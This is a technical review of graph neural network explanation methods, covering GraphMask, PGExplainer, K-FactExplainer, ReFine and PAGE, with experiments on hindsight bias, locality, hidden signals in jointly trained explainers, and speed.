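| Noise ε | Sample s | After stretching | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
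| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1 |

A gate is open, at least slightly, whenever the stretched sample is above 0. Louizos and colleagues derive the probability of this:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(ω − τ log(−l / r)).

Here −l/r is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, and a third of its logarithm is −0.60, so at a score of 0 the gate is open with probability σ(0.60) = 0.65. It is exactly 0 in 35.5% of samples, exactly 1 in another 35.5%, and a fraction in the remaining 29%. The fractional values give gradient descent a slope to follow.

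GraphMask adds a bias of 2 to every score, so if the gate network's own output is 0, the probability that a gate is open at the start of training is σ(2.60) = 0.93. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that starting with the gates open is essential for learning.

### Counting open gates under a constraint

GraphMask minimises the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of each gate's probability of being open, over all edges and layers. Nitrobenzene has 14 bonds, and each carries a message in both directions, so a three-layer GNN has 84 gates. At the start of training, about 78 of them are open on average.

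This count penalizes a weight of 0.1 as much as a weight of 1. DGL's version of PGExplainer instead penalizes the sum of the weights, so a weight of 0.1 adds only a tenth as much as a weight of 1, and the explainer can lower the penalty by shrinking weights without removing any information. GraphMask's final mask value is the probability that the gate is open, not the gate's average size, because any value above 0 can let information through. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiments, these probabilities ended up close to either 0 or 1.

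PGExplainer combines prediction error and mask size in one loss with fixed weights. GraphMask instead sets a limit on the error and looks for the smallest mask within it. Let D be the difference between the GNN's outputs on the full and the masked graph, and β the tolerance, which is 0.03 in all the experiments. The objective is

max over λ, min over gates and baselines: Σ [expected open gates + λ × (D − β)],

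where the sum runs over all training graphs. How D measures the difference depends on the type of output. Suppose it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the GNN originally gave nitrobenzene a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. Masking may then lower the probability to 0.88, where D is 0.029, but not to 0.87, where it is 0.036.

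The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes prediction errors relative to open gates. Training raises λ while D exceeds the tolerance and lowers it once D is below the tolerance, which allows more gates to close. Because the whole dataset shares one λ, the tolerance applies to the average of D across graphs, and D can be well above 0.03 for an unusual graph if it is lower for the others.

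GraphMask trains its gates from the top layer down, starting with gates in the top layer only. After a set number of rounds, it adds gates to the layer below and trains both sets together, and it repeats this until every layer has gates. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that this order helped, but they don't say why. One likely reason is that closing a gate in the bottom layer changes every later message that depends on it, whereas closing one in the top layer affects only the final node vectors.

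### Hindsight bias on star graphs

GraphMask approximates erasure search, which looks for the largest set of edges that one can delete from a graph without changing the prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that erasure search, like GNNExplainer, suffers from hindsight bias because it searches separately for each graph.

They demonstrate this on a task where they know which edges the GNN must use. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 leaves, and each edge has a colour. A query names two colours, x and y, and a one-layer GNN predicts whether x-coloured edges outnumber y-coloured ones. The trained GNN classified every example correctly, which requires counting both colours, so the correct mask contains all edges of those two colours and no others.

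Suppose a star graph has four red, two blue and three green edges, and the query is whether it has more red edges than blue ones. The GNN's answer is yes, because 4 > 2. A per-instance explainer can keep a single red edge and drop the rest, because 1 > 0 also gives yes. When the answer is no, it can drop every edge, because 0 is not greater than 0.

Precision is the share of kept edges that belong in the correct mask, recall is the share of the correct mask that the method kept, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The one-edge mask in the example has a precision of 100%, a recall of 16.7% and an F1 of 28.6%. These happen to be exactly the average scores of erasure search:

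| Method | Shared weights | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | no | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | no | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, non-amortized | no | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | yes | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | no | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortized | yes | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each message as the messages grow from zero to full strength. The information bottleneck method blends messages with random noise to find which ones the prediction depends on. These two methods and GNNExplainer return graded scores, so for each method Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on separate validation graphs. This favours the competing methods, since real data has no correct mask for tuning the cut-off. The code they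 released includes the task and a script that scores masks against the correct ones.

The non-amortized version of GraphMask has the same hard concrete gates and the same objective as the amortized version, but it fits a free score for each gate directly to the graph it is explaining. Its F1 is 58 points lower. Poor optimization is an unlikely cause, because a perfect search does even worse. The non-amortized version seems to fail because it comes close to achieving its objective. Related evidence comes from a text task, where De Cao and colleagues found that the non-amortized version of DiffMask and exact erasure search largely agreed on which words to keep, with an F1 of 81%.

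Amortized GraphMask cannot take the same shortcut. All leaves in a star start with the same vector, which encodes the query, so the gate's inputs for an edge depend only on the query and the edge's colour. The gate must therefore treat all red edges alike in every graph with the same query. Dropping blue edges would make the GNN wrongly answer yes for a star with two red edges and four blue ones, and dropping red edges would make it always answer no. Green edges are the only ones the gate can drop without causing errors in the training data.

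### Restricted inputs or shared weights?

Unlike the non-amortized version, amortized GraphMask uses the same weights for all graphs, and its gates have no look-ahead, meaning their inputs exclude anything the GNN computes later. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call these two differences together "amortisation" and do not test them separately. But the star task is simple enough to work out what each would achieve alone.

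Suppose a gate network without look-ahead trains on just one graph, the star with four red, two blue and three green edges. It has to treat the red edges alike, so it cannot keep only one of them. But it can drop both blue edges, because 4 > 0 also gives yes, and its recall is then 67%. A network that trains on all graphs but also receives the GNN's output can learn to drop every edge when the answer is no and to keep only the x-coloured edges when the answer is yes. The near-perfect score therefore depends on both training on all graphs and having no look-ahead.

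The results in the table suggest that even the combination of shared weights and gates without look-ahead is not always sufficient. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck method to graphs using both, yet its F1 is only 52.6%. It differs from GraphMask in using graded gates, random noise in place of a learned baseline, and another penalty, and at least one of these differences must matter a great deal. Conversely, integrated gradients reaches 90.8% with no shared network. It never searches for a smallest set of edges, so nothing in the method favours discarding useful ones. Its errors arise because the size of its scores varies with the number of edges, so no single cut-off suits all graphs.

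De Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the gate's inputs. Their network takes a sequence of digits and a query naming two digits, such as 8 and 1, and predicts whether the sequence contains more of the first than the second. For that query, DiffMask's gate keeps every digit when it has access only to the digits, before the network has combined them with the query, but keeps only the 8s and 1s when it has access to the next layer, which includes the query. Both gates have shared weights, so the difference comes from their inputs.

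The experiment also shows a drawback of having no look-ahead. The first mask includes 3s and 9s, which the network does not use later. A gate has to keep an input when it lacks the information to rule it out, so the mask can include more than the model used. The star task cannot reveal this problem because the gate has access to the query from the start.

PGExplainer's scoring network does have look-ahead, because it works from the GNN's final embeddings. In a star, the centre's final embedding encodes the outcome of the count, so PGExplainer could learn to drop every edge when the answer is no. Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not test PGExplainer, since the two methods appeared at about the same time. Their result supports GraphMask's kind of amortized explainer and doesn't automatically extend to PGExplainer.

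### Is a single edge a wrong answer?

A defender of GNNExplainer could argue that a single red edge is a correct explanation by the method's own standard, since its objective is to find a small subgraph that preserves the GNN's prediction, and one red edge is enough to do that. GNNExplainer's precision of 100% shows that it never kept an irrelevant edge. It scores badly only because the test defines the correct mask as everything the GNN used.

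But people are likely to mistake the mask for an account of what the GNN used and draw false conclusions. A mask without blue edges suggests that blue edges did not matter, yet adding two more to the example would tie the count at four each and change the answer to no. The choice of edge is also arbitrary, since any of the four red ones would do. When the answer is no, the mask is empty for every graph.

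De Cao and colleagues give an example in which a model must find in a text where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. Exact erasure search discards the question and keeps little more than the answer. The model does return the same answer when given only that phrase, but this does not show that it ignored the question when the question was in the input.

The objection is partly right. A minimal sufficient mask can be useful if it is labeled as one, and the star-graph test measures GNNExplainer against a standard that its objective does not include. But that standard is the right one for describing what the GNN computed.

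### Question answering

Schlichtkrull and colleagues next applied GraphMask to two GNNs for language tasks, which some of them had helped build. The first, which has three layers, answers questions that require combining facts from several documents. Its nodes are mentions of entities such as people and places. Three types of edge connect mentions that have the same wording, occur in the same document or refer to the same thing, and a fourth connects all remaining pairs.

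GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and the GNN's accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. About half of the kept edges were in the bottom layer. The other methods placed most of the importance in the top layer, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared with the effect of disabling each layer:

| Layer | Accuracy without the layer's edges | GraphMask | GraphMask, non-amortized | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients |
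|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 33.1% | 51.6% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 28.8% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 33.0% |
| Top | 52.0% | 19.6% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

The last four columns give each layer's share of the kept edges or of the total importance. Removing the bottom layer lowers accuracy by 26 points, while removing the top layer lowers it by 7, so explanations that give the bottom layer almost no share look unfaithful. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's masks and found that most kept only top-layer edges that point to the predicted answer, which is the same shortcut as keeping one red edge.

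There are two reasons for caution about this comparison. First, in another test, removing all the edges that GraphMask had kept in all three layers left accuracy at 45.2%, higher than the 33.1% after removing the bottom layer alone. This is probably because GraphMask replaces the missing messages with baselines, while the layer test removes them outright and gives the GNN inputs unlike those in its training data. If so, part of the 26-point drop reflects this disruption and not the importance of the layer. Second, bottom-layer gates have the least information about what the GNN will need later, so GraphMask may keep more edges there for the same reason that DiffMask's first gate kept every digit.

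An earlier test had suggested that edges between mentions of the same thing contributed little to the GNN. GraphMask kept some of these edges, and only 2.3% of those it kept also connected mentions with the same wording, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset. The GNN apparently relies on them in harder cases, where matching words is not enough. The edges GraphMask kept also connected the entity in the question to the predicted answer 72.1% of the time, and to the average candidate answer 69.2% of the time. This suggests that the GNN also gathers evidence for rival answers, much as the star-graph GNN counts both colours. A mask that only supported the predicted answer would hide this.

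### Semantic role labelling

The second task is to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. For the verb "sold" in "Mary sold the car", the system should label Mary as the seller and the car as the thing sold. The graph is the sentence's syntactic tree. Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied two models, one that combines a single GNN layer with an LSTM (a network that reads the sentence word by word) and one with only GNN layers. GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in the first and 16% in the second.

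They then removed random portions of the messages that GraphMask had kept:

| Messages kept | Question answering (accuracy) | Role labelling, LSTM and GNN (F1) | Role labelling, GNN only (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| GraphMask's selection | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| 75% of the selection | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% of the selection | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| 25% of the selection | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
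| None | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

Discarding 96% of the messages lowers the first role-labelling system's score by half a point, and discarding a quarter of the remaining 4% lowers it by another 3.5. The retained messages are therefore sufficient for nearly all of the GNN's performance, and few of them are unnecessary. However, this test cannot detect hindsight bias. A mask with a single red edge would also pass, because keeping that edge preserves the prediction and removing it ruins the prediction. In the paper, only the star graphs have a correct mask available for comparison.

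The role-labelling GNN has its own graded gates, which scale every message, but a low gate evidently does not mark an unimportant one. The gates average 0.16. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed the messages whose gates were more than one standard deviation below average, the F1 fell by 16.1%, although this removed only 42% of the edges. This result supports requiring exact zeros in an explanation.

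In the version with an LSTM, 88% of the kept edges point to words that fill a role. For verbs, the most important edges link them to subjects and objects, while several common edge types, including punctuation, are entirely superfluous. These patterns match what linguists would expect, which makes the masks plausible but not necessarily faithful.

Exact zeros can also be a disadvantage. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) tested GraphMask, GNNExplainer and a method based on attention weights on GNNs that coordinate groups of agents, and found GraphMask's explanations the least faithful. The paper attributes this to GraphMask's all-or-nothing gates, which cannot represent one agent slightly influencing another. Training the GNN to concentrate its attention on fewer neighbours improved GraphMask's faithfulness but did not eliminate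 the difference.

### TxGNN: explaining drug predictions

TxGNN is a GNN that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease, including diseases with no approved treatment. Its medical knowledge graph has 123,527 nodes, such as drugs, diseases and genes, and about 8 million edges. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) state that its explanations come from an adapted GraphMask. They call the approach "self-explaining", but it is post-hoc because they train the gates after the GNN.

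The adaptation has a separate gate network and baseline for each type of relation in each layer. It measures the squared change in the prediction and uses a starting bias of 3. Huang and colleagues also explain that open gates are important at the start because dropping edges at random would change the predictions so much that training would mainly correct them and do little to reduce the size of the mask. The example in the TxGNN software package sets a tolerance of 0.005, which corresponds to a change of about 0.07 in the predicted probability.

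As Huang and colleagues describe it, the gate takes as input the messages of the two nodes that an edge connects, but not the drug and disease in question. An edge therefore has the same score whichever pair a doctor asks about. An explanation is specific to a pair because it uses high-scoring paths chosen to connect that drug and disease. For example, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite for a rare disorder of water balance, and the path ran from the disorder through the gene *AVPR2*, congestive heart failure and the gene *NPR1* to the drug.

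In one test, Huang and colleagues kept only the edges with scores above 0.5, 14.9% of the total, and TxGNN's AUPRC fell from 0.890 to 0.886. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the model separates true drug–disease pairs from false ones.) With only the other 85.1% of edges, it fell to 0.628. They conclude that the explanations accurately reflect TxGNN's internal reasoning. The selected edges are enough to keep performance almost unchanged, and the model does much worse with only the rest, but GraphMask is trained to preserve predictions with few edges. As with the language tasks, a mask with hindsight bias could produce the same pattern.

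The TxGNN researchers also added and removed edges in order of importance and compared the results with those of GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and the information bottleneck. The highest-ranked edges had a large effect on performance, and TxGNN's scores changed the least when the researchers altered the knowledge graph at random. For three rare diseases, they found the paths consistent with the medical literature, which supports the paths' plausibility but doesn't test their faithfulness to the model.

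Twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged whether 16 of TxGNN's predictions were correct, some with explanations and some without. Explanations raised their accuracy by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and eleven of the twelve found the predictions and explanations valuable. But 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so accepting every one would have given 75% accuracy. Explanations could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people more trusting, and the study didn't include misleading explanations to test for this.

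## The case that a shared network loses faithfulness

On the star graphs, sharing one network brought GraphMask's masks much closer to what the GNN used. But sharing may also make masks less faithful, because a shared network works from a few vectors per edge and applies the same weights to every graph, whereas a per-instance search can respond to anything in a graph that affects the prediction.

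### Scores that depend only on a neighbourhood

Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, call an explainer r-local if its decision about each node depends only on the part of the graph within r edges of that node. They argue that PGExplainer is L-local when it explains a graph classifier with L layers, because it scores each edge from the embeddings of its two endpoints, and each embedding depends only on the part of the graph within L edges of that endpoint.

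Suppose a three-layer GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it contains an NO₂ group or an NH₂ group. Nitrobenzene has only the NO₂ group, aniline has only the NH₂ group, and 4-nitroaniline has both, on opposite sides of the carbon ring, with five bonds between the two nitrogens. After three layers, the embedding of the NO₂ nitrogen covers atoms up to three bonds away, which doesn't include the carbon that holds the NH₂ group. PGExplainer therefore gives the N–O bonds in 4-nitroaniline exactly the same scores as in nitrobenzene, and the N–H bonds the same scores as in aniline.

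Suppose an explanation may contain only two bonds. The natural choice is the two N–O bonds for nitrobenzene and the two N–H bonds for aniline. If PGExplainer selects these bonds in both molecules, it keeps all four in 4-nitroaniline, twice the budget. If it gives each bond a probability of one half, it meets the budget for 4-nitroaniline, but a sampled explanation of nitrobenzene contains both N–O bonds only a quarter of the time. An explainer with information about the whole molecule could keep the NO₂ group when present and the NH₂ group otherwise.

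Huang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about graphs with several possible motifs, where the label is 1 if at least one is present. The motifs occur independently of each other and lie more than r edges apart. The proof has four steps:

1. If the objective puts enough weight on reproducing the label, the best explainer returns one of the motifs present, because an ideal classifier gives the same answer for that motif alone.
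2. A local explainer keeps a motif's edges with probabilities that depend on whether that motif is present, and not on the others.
3. The average size of its explanations is therefore at least the sum, over all motifs, of how often the motif occurs times how many of its edges the explainer keeps on average.
4. The budget for the average size is the size of the largest motif, so the explainer cannot keep every motif's edges with probability 1, and it sometimes returns an incomplete one.

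The last step works only if the motifs are common. If each chemical group occurs with probability p, keeping every group in full takes 4p bonds on average, which exceeds a budget of two only when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.3, the average is 1.2 bonds, which is within the budget. The argument would cover rarer motifs if the budget applied to each explanation rather than to the average.

The theorem also assumes that the right explanation of 4-nitroaniline is a single group. Erasure search follows this standard on the star graphs. If the GNN responded to both groups, the mask with all four bonds is more faithful, and locality leads PGExplainer to that mask.

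Locality does more harm when the GNN's use of an edge depends on a distant part of the graph. Suppose the GNN ignores an NO₂ group when a group at the other end of the molecule makes it harmless. PGExplainer gives the N–O bonds the same scores whether or not that other group is present, so at least one of the two masks is wrong. GNNExplainer avoids this because it adjusts each mask value according to its effect on the final prediction. The problem largely disappears for node classification, because the scoring network also receives the embedding of the node being explained, which covers everything that can affect the prediction.

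### The factorized explainer

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose K-FactExplainer, which has k scoring networks like PGExplainer's. Another network takes the embeddings of all the nodes and outputs k weights that add up to 1. The probability of an edge is the weighted average of its k scores:

p_ij = Σ_t w_t ω_ij^(t).

In the chemical example, one scoring network could pick out N–O bonds and another N–H bonds. The weighting network would put all its weight on the first whenever the molecule contains NO₂, and on the second otherwise. The theorem's last part shows that k never has to exceed the number of motifs. That number is usually unknown, so Huang and colleagues estimate k by running an ordinary PGExplainer and counting the neighbourhoods needed to cover each explanation.

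They report these AUCs for motif recovery, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | PGExplainer | K-FactExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| BA-Community | 0.825 | 0.974 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.760 | 0.779 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.679 | 0.770 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.566 | 0.821 |
| Mutagenicity data | 0.843 | 0.915 |

Two of the larger gains are uncertain. On BA-2motifs, the paper's own results for seven values of k between 1 and 60 never exceed 0.588, which is hard to reconcile with 0.821. On the mutagenicity data, PGExplainer's standard deviation across runs was 0.162, more than twice the gain.

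Most of these datasets also have only one motif per class, so they can't test the theorem. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains on them to a different weakness. A GNN layer compresses many messages into one short vector, so different neighbourhoods can end up with similar embeddings, and several scoring networks recover some of what a single one misses. On BA-Community, going from one scoring network to 60 raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.952 with 20-dimensional embeddings, but only from 0.893 to 0.897 with 80-dimensional ones. On Tree-Cycles, one scoring network with 80-dimensional embeddings reached 0.871, while 60 networks with 20-dimensional embeddings reached 0.778. The information that the GNN passes to the explainer seems to matter more here than the number of scoring networks.

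To test locality directly, Huang and colleagues built BA-4motifs, a dataset of 1,000 graphs in two classes, with two possible motifs for each class. They measured how much of the best-covered motif appears among the top-ranked edges. PGExplainer covered 43% of it, and K-FactExplainer covered 44%, 62% and 71% with one, two and three scoring networks. This is the best evidence that locality makes explanations worse. But GNNExplainer, which is not local, covered only 11%, so the result doesn't support going back to per-instance explanations.

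### Subgraphs that carry only the label

A separate argument concerns the objective. Many papers derive graph explainers from the graph information bottleneck, which looks for the explanation G′ that minimises

I(G, G′) − α I(G′, Y).

Here I is mutual information, Y is the label and α is a weight. The first term penalises information in the explanation about the graph and the second rewards information about the label, with the aim of finding a small explanation that is sufficient to predict the label.

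An explanation can reveal the label without explaining anything. Suppose half of all molecules are mutagenic, and an explainer marks a carbon–hydrogen bond in every mutagenic molecule and a carbon–carbon bond in all the rest. The mask determines the label, so I(G′, Y) is 1 bit, the maximum. I(G, G′) is also 1 bit, because the mask reveals nothing about the molecule except its label, so the objective is 1 − α. Now suppose another explainer marks the real cause, which takes one of four equally common forms in mutagenic molecules. Its mask also reveals which form is present, so I(G, G′) rises to 2 bits and the objective to 2 − α. Since training minimizes the objective, it favors the first explainer, even though its masks don't show what makes a molecule mutagenic.

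Huang and colleagues prove that such solutions exist whenever the label is a fixed function of the graph, and in some noisier cases. Their proof starts with an explainer that minimises the objective and replaces its output for each graph with a random draw from its outputs for all graphs with the same label. The draw is just as informative about the label and can't be more informative about the individual graph, so the new explainer is also optimal. However, the drawn subgraph need not be part of the graph being explained, and an edge mask can only mark edges in that graph. To produce such a solution, a mask would need some feature that every graph shares, such as the carbon bonds above.

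Their modified objective replaces the reward term with a cross-entropy:

I(G, G′) + α CE(Y, f(G′)),

where f is the GNN being explained. It is no longer enough that somebody could work out the label from the explanation. The GNN itself has to predict it, and a lone carbon–hydrogen bond would presumably not make it predict "mutagenic".

The paper acknowledges that PGExplainer and GNNExplainer already use a cross-entropy of this kind. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues adopted it because it was easier to compute, and Huang and colleagues give a better reason for using it. The theorem is therefore a criticism of the principle people cite for these methods, and applies little to the loss the methods minimise. A GNN may still respond unpredictably to fragments unlike its training graphs, a concern that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs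 for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*.

### Hidden signals in the choice of edges

A code like the one with carbon bonds works only if the same mark means the same thing in every graph. Separate searches cannot establish such a code, but training a shared network on many graphs can. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that such codes arise in L2X, which trains a feature selector together with a surrogate model.

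Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on handwritten digits and had its selector choose a single pixel out of 784. From that pixel, the surrogate identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel contains far too little information for this. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and then picked a pixel location to signal the answer, and the surrogate had learned which locations meant which digits. To test for this, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a predictor trained on random selections of pixels, which prevents it from learning the selector's code. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing.

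The general result applies when the label is a fixed function of the input and there are at least as many features as classes. Under these conditions, the joint training objective with a penalty on the number of selected features reaches its optimum when the selector picks at most one feature per input.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a mortality prediction should rely on heart imaging, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pick the heart imaging and leave out troponin, because the surrogate can infer the troponin result from that choice. Troponin then never appears in an explanation, although every prediction depends on it. On three artificial datasets with a feature like this, L2X selected it between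 24% and 62% of the time. Jethani and colleagues' own amortized method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections and selected the feature every time. *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds that L2X can leak information in a broader range of problems, with any number of classes.

PGExplainer has enough information to send such a signal when it explains a node, because that node's final embedding determines the prediction. It may lack that information when it explains a whole graph, because the endpoints of a single edge may not be enough to determine the prediction. GraphMask limits the risk in both cases because its gates don't receive anything the GNN computes later.

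A signal in the mask also works only if the model that receives the mask can decode it. L2X trains that model jointly with the explainer, whereas PGExplainer passes its masked graphs to a GNN whose weights are fixed. The GNN can't learn a code, so the theorems about joint training do not apply. It may still respond to some masks in a way that happens to serve as a code, as the star-graph GNN does when it outputs "no" for an empty mask, but this is a possibility and not a measured result.

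Researchers have demonstrated this loss of faithfulness on graphs when the explainer and classifier are trained jointly. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied self-explainable GNNs, in which one part selects a subgraph and another learns to classify the graph from that selection. In one of their datasets, the task is to tell whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one irrelevant green node and one irrelevant violet node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular designs can reach the lowest possible error by selecting the green node for one class and the violet node for the other.

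They then trained three designs to do this on purpose. All three classified at least 99% of the test graphs correctly while giving almost exactly the planted explanations. A fidelity test that deletes everything outside the explanation rejected only 12% to 32% of these explanations. A new test, which also adds back parts of the original graph, rejected about half.

Similar explanations appeared without manipulation in models that the researchers had tuned to select few nodes. On images of digits converted to graphs, one design highlighted background pixels and still classified 87% of the images correctly. Another design, GSAT, highlighted the digits, so joint training can produce hidden signals but doesn't always do so. The result applies most directly to the version of PGExplainer that Luo and colleagues trained together with the GNN in 2024, since that GNN can adapt to the explainer's choices.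 For the ordinary version, hidden signalling is inferred from the explainer's inputs.

### One set of weights for every graph

PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both assume that edges are independent. This assumption is sometimes counted among the drawbacks of a shared network, but it is weak evidence against sharing one because GNNExplainer doesn't. Chen and colleagues still use the assumption in their 2024 explainer, and K-FactExplainer's edges are also independent because it averages its probabilities before sampling.

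The amortization gap arises from sharing, and research on other kinds of data supports both sides on how much it matters. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) note that amortized explainers can give misleading explanations for some inputs. Their method detects the poor explanations and improves them with extra computation, and the user decides what share of inputs receives this computation. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) is more favourable to sharing. It reports that training one model across a dataset, even on noisy targets, is often more efficient than approximating each explanation separately, and that the trained models work well on new examples.

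### Training once, then fine-tuning

If the problem is that a shared network compromises between graphs, an explainer can learn from many graphs first and then adjust to each one. *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with ReFine, which is semi-amortized in Amos's terms.

ReFine has a separate explainer network for each class the GNN can predict. In the first stage, each network trains on the graphs that the GNN assigns to its class, with a cross-entropy loss much like PGExplainer's. A contrastive loss makes the masked graphs similar within a class and different between classes. In the second stage, the network takes about 20 more gradient steps on the graph being explained. At each step, it samples a fixed number of edges according to their scores and checks whether the GNN makes the same prediction from them. Sampling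 whole sets can help it find edges that work together, such as the two N–O bonds of one group.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the GNN predicts the same class from the explanation alone, averaged over explanations that keep from 10% to 100% of the edges:

| Method | Mutagenicity | Scenes | Digits | BA-3motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.535 | 0.528 |
| PGExplainer | 0.631 | 0.790 | 0.504 | 0.586 |
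| ReFine, class networks only | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.526 | 0.610 |
| ReFine, with contrastive loss | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.587 | 0.616 |
| ReFine, with fine-tuning as well | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.636 | 0.630 |

The scenes are 4,443 graphs of objects in photographs, and BA-3motif consists of 3,000 artificial graphs with one of three motifs.

PGExplainer preserves the prediction less often than GNNExplainer on three of the four datasets, and trails it by 26 points on the molecules. Both methods optimise something close to this measure, so a large amortization gap would produce this pattern, although poor training could as well. ReFine, which trains a separate network for each class, avoids most of the shortfall on the molecules even before fine-tuning. PGExplainer may therefore have lost more there by sharing one network across classes than by sharing it across individual graphs. However, ReFine's networks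 also compute their own node embeddings instead of reusing the GNN's, so the improvement may not come only from separating the classes.

The difference between the last two rows best isolates what fine-tuning on each graph adds. It is about 0.01 on three datasets and 0.05 on the digits. There, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.4% to 71.4% for explanations with 40% of the edges, and from 61.4% to 82.0% for those with 60%. These two gains account for the whole rise in the average, which implies that fine-tuning brought no net gain at the other sizes.

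A higher score here doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful mask. Fine-tuning searches for edges that preserve one known prediction, which is how hindsight bias arises. On BA-3motif, the only one of the four datasets with known motifs, fine-tuning raised the share of motif edges among the top five from just 0.299 to 0.304.

ReFine's masks may also contain hidden signals, because the predicted class determines which network produces the mask. For images of the digit 8, the first stage highlighted edges in the background instead of the digit. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the GNN relies on the background. That may be right, but a network trained only on 8s could also have learned to select background edges that make the GNN predict 8, even if the GNN normally relies on other edges.

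Fine-tuning loses much of the speed that motivates using a shared network. It took 0.82 seconds per molecule, compared with 0.03 for PGExplainer and 2.03 for GNNExplainer. On the digits it took 0.54 seconds, only a little less than GNNExplainer's 0.64.

### Generating the subgraph directly

Some amortized explainers generate the explanation's whole adjacency matrix instead of scoring edges one at a time. They use a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's surroundings into a short vector and reconstructs the edges from these vectors. *PAGE* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods of this kind, Gem and OrphicX, and then introduces its own.

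Before training its autoencoder, Gem removes each edge of a training graph in turn and records how much the GNN's error increases. The edges with the largest effects form a target subgraph, which the autoencoder learns to reproduce. Qiu and colleagues object that testing edges one at a time treats them as independent. In 4-nitroaniline, for instance, removing any one bond leaves the amino or nitro group intact, so the prediction may not change and no bond would seem important. The autoencoder would then learn from a target that misses both groups.

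OrphicX searches for causes among an autoencoder's compressed features instead of among edges. It estimates the effects of these features from only five sampled nodes per graph, however large the graph is. Qiu and colleagues found that removing this estimate from the training loss made little difference to the results.

PAGE replaces the estimate with a second network, the discriminator. A two-layer encoder computes a vector for each node, and PAGE splits the vector into a part that should determine the prediction and a part that it discards. The discriminator learns to predict the GNN's output from the first part. Then its weights are frozen and the encoder trains further against it. The mask value for an edge is

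m_ij = σ(c_i · c_j),

where c_i and c_j are the retained parts of the endpoints' vectors.

PAGE's formula uses only the two endpoint vectors, and its two-layer encoder covers only two edges in each direction, so the locality argument applies to PAGE at least as strongly as to PGExplainer with a three-layer GNN. Qiu and colleagues say that PAGE works at the level of whole graphs and not of nodes or edges, but this describes the discriminator during training. Hidden signalling is also a concern, since the encoder and the discriminator train together and could settle on features that merely encode the class. As a safeguard, additional loss terms in PAGE's first stage require the GNN's prediction on the masked graph to match both the discriminator's output and the original prediction.

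The evidence that direct generation improves faithfulness comes mainly from the methods' developers. Qiu and colleagues report that PAGE is more faithful, more accurate and faster than the methods they compared it with. *GANExplainer* (2023), which introduces a competing generator, shows a molecule for which the GNN changes its prediction when given Gem's subgraph but not when given GNNExplainer's. One molecule is little evidence of how often this happens, but this kind of failure can be expected when a network is trained to imitate target subgraphs and its output is never checked against the GNN.

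## Speed and consistency

Sharing one network may make the masks less faithful, but it also produces them faster and should make them vary less from one occasion to the next.

### How much faster?

Luo and colleagues measured how long each method takes to explain one new prediction:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 650.60 ms | 10.92 ms | 59 times |
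| BA-Community | 696.61 ms | 24.07 ms | 29 times |
| Tree-Cycles | 690.13 ms | 6.36 ms | 108 times |
| Tree-Grid | 713.40 ms | 6.72 ms | 106 times |
| BA-2motifs | 934.72 ms | 80.13 ms | 12 times |
| Mutagenicity | 409.98 ms | 9.68 ms | 42 times |

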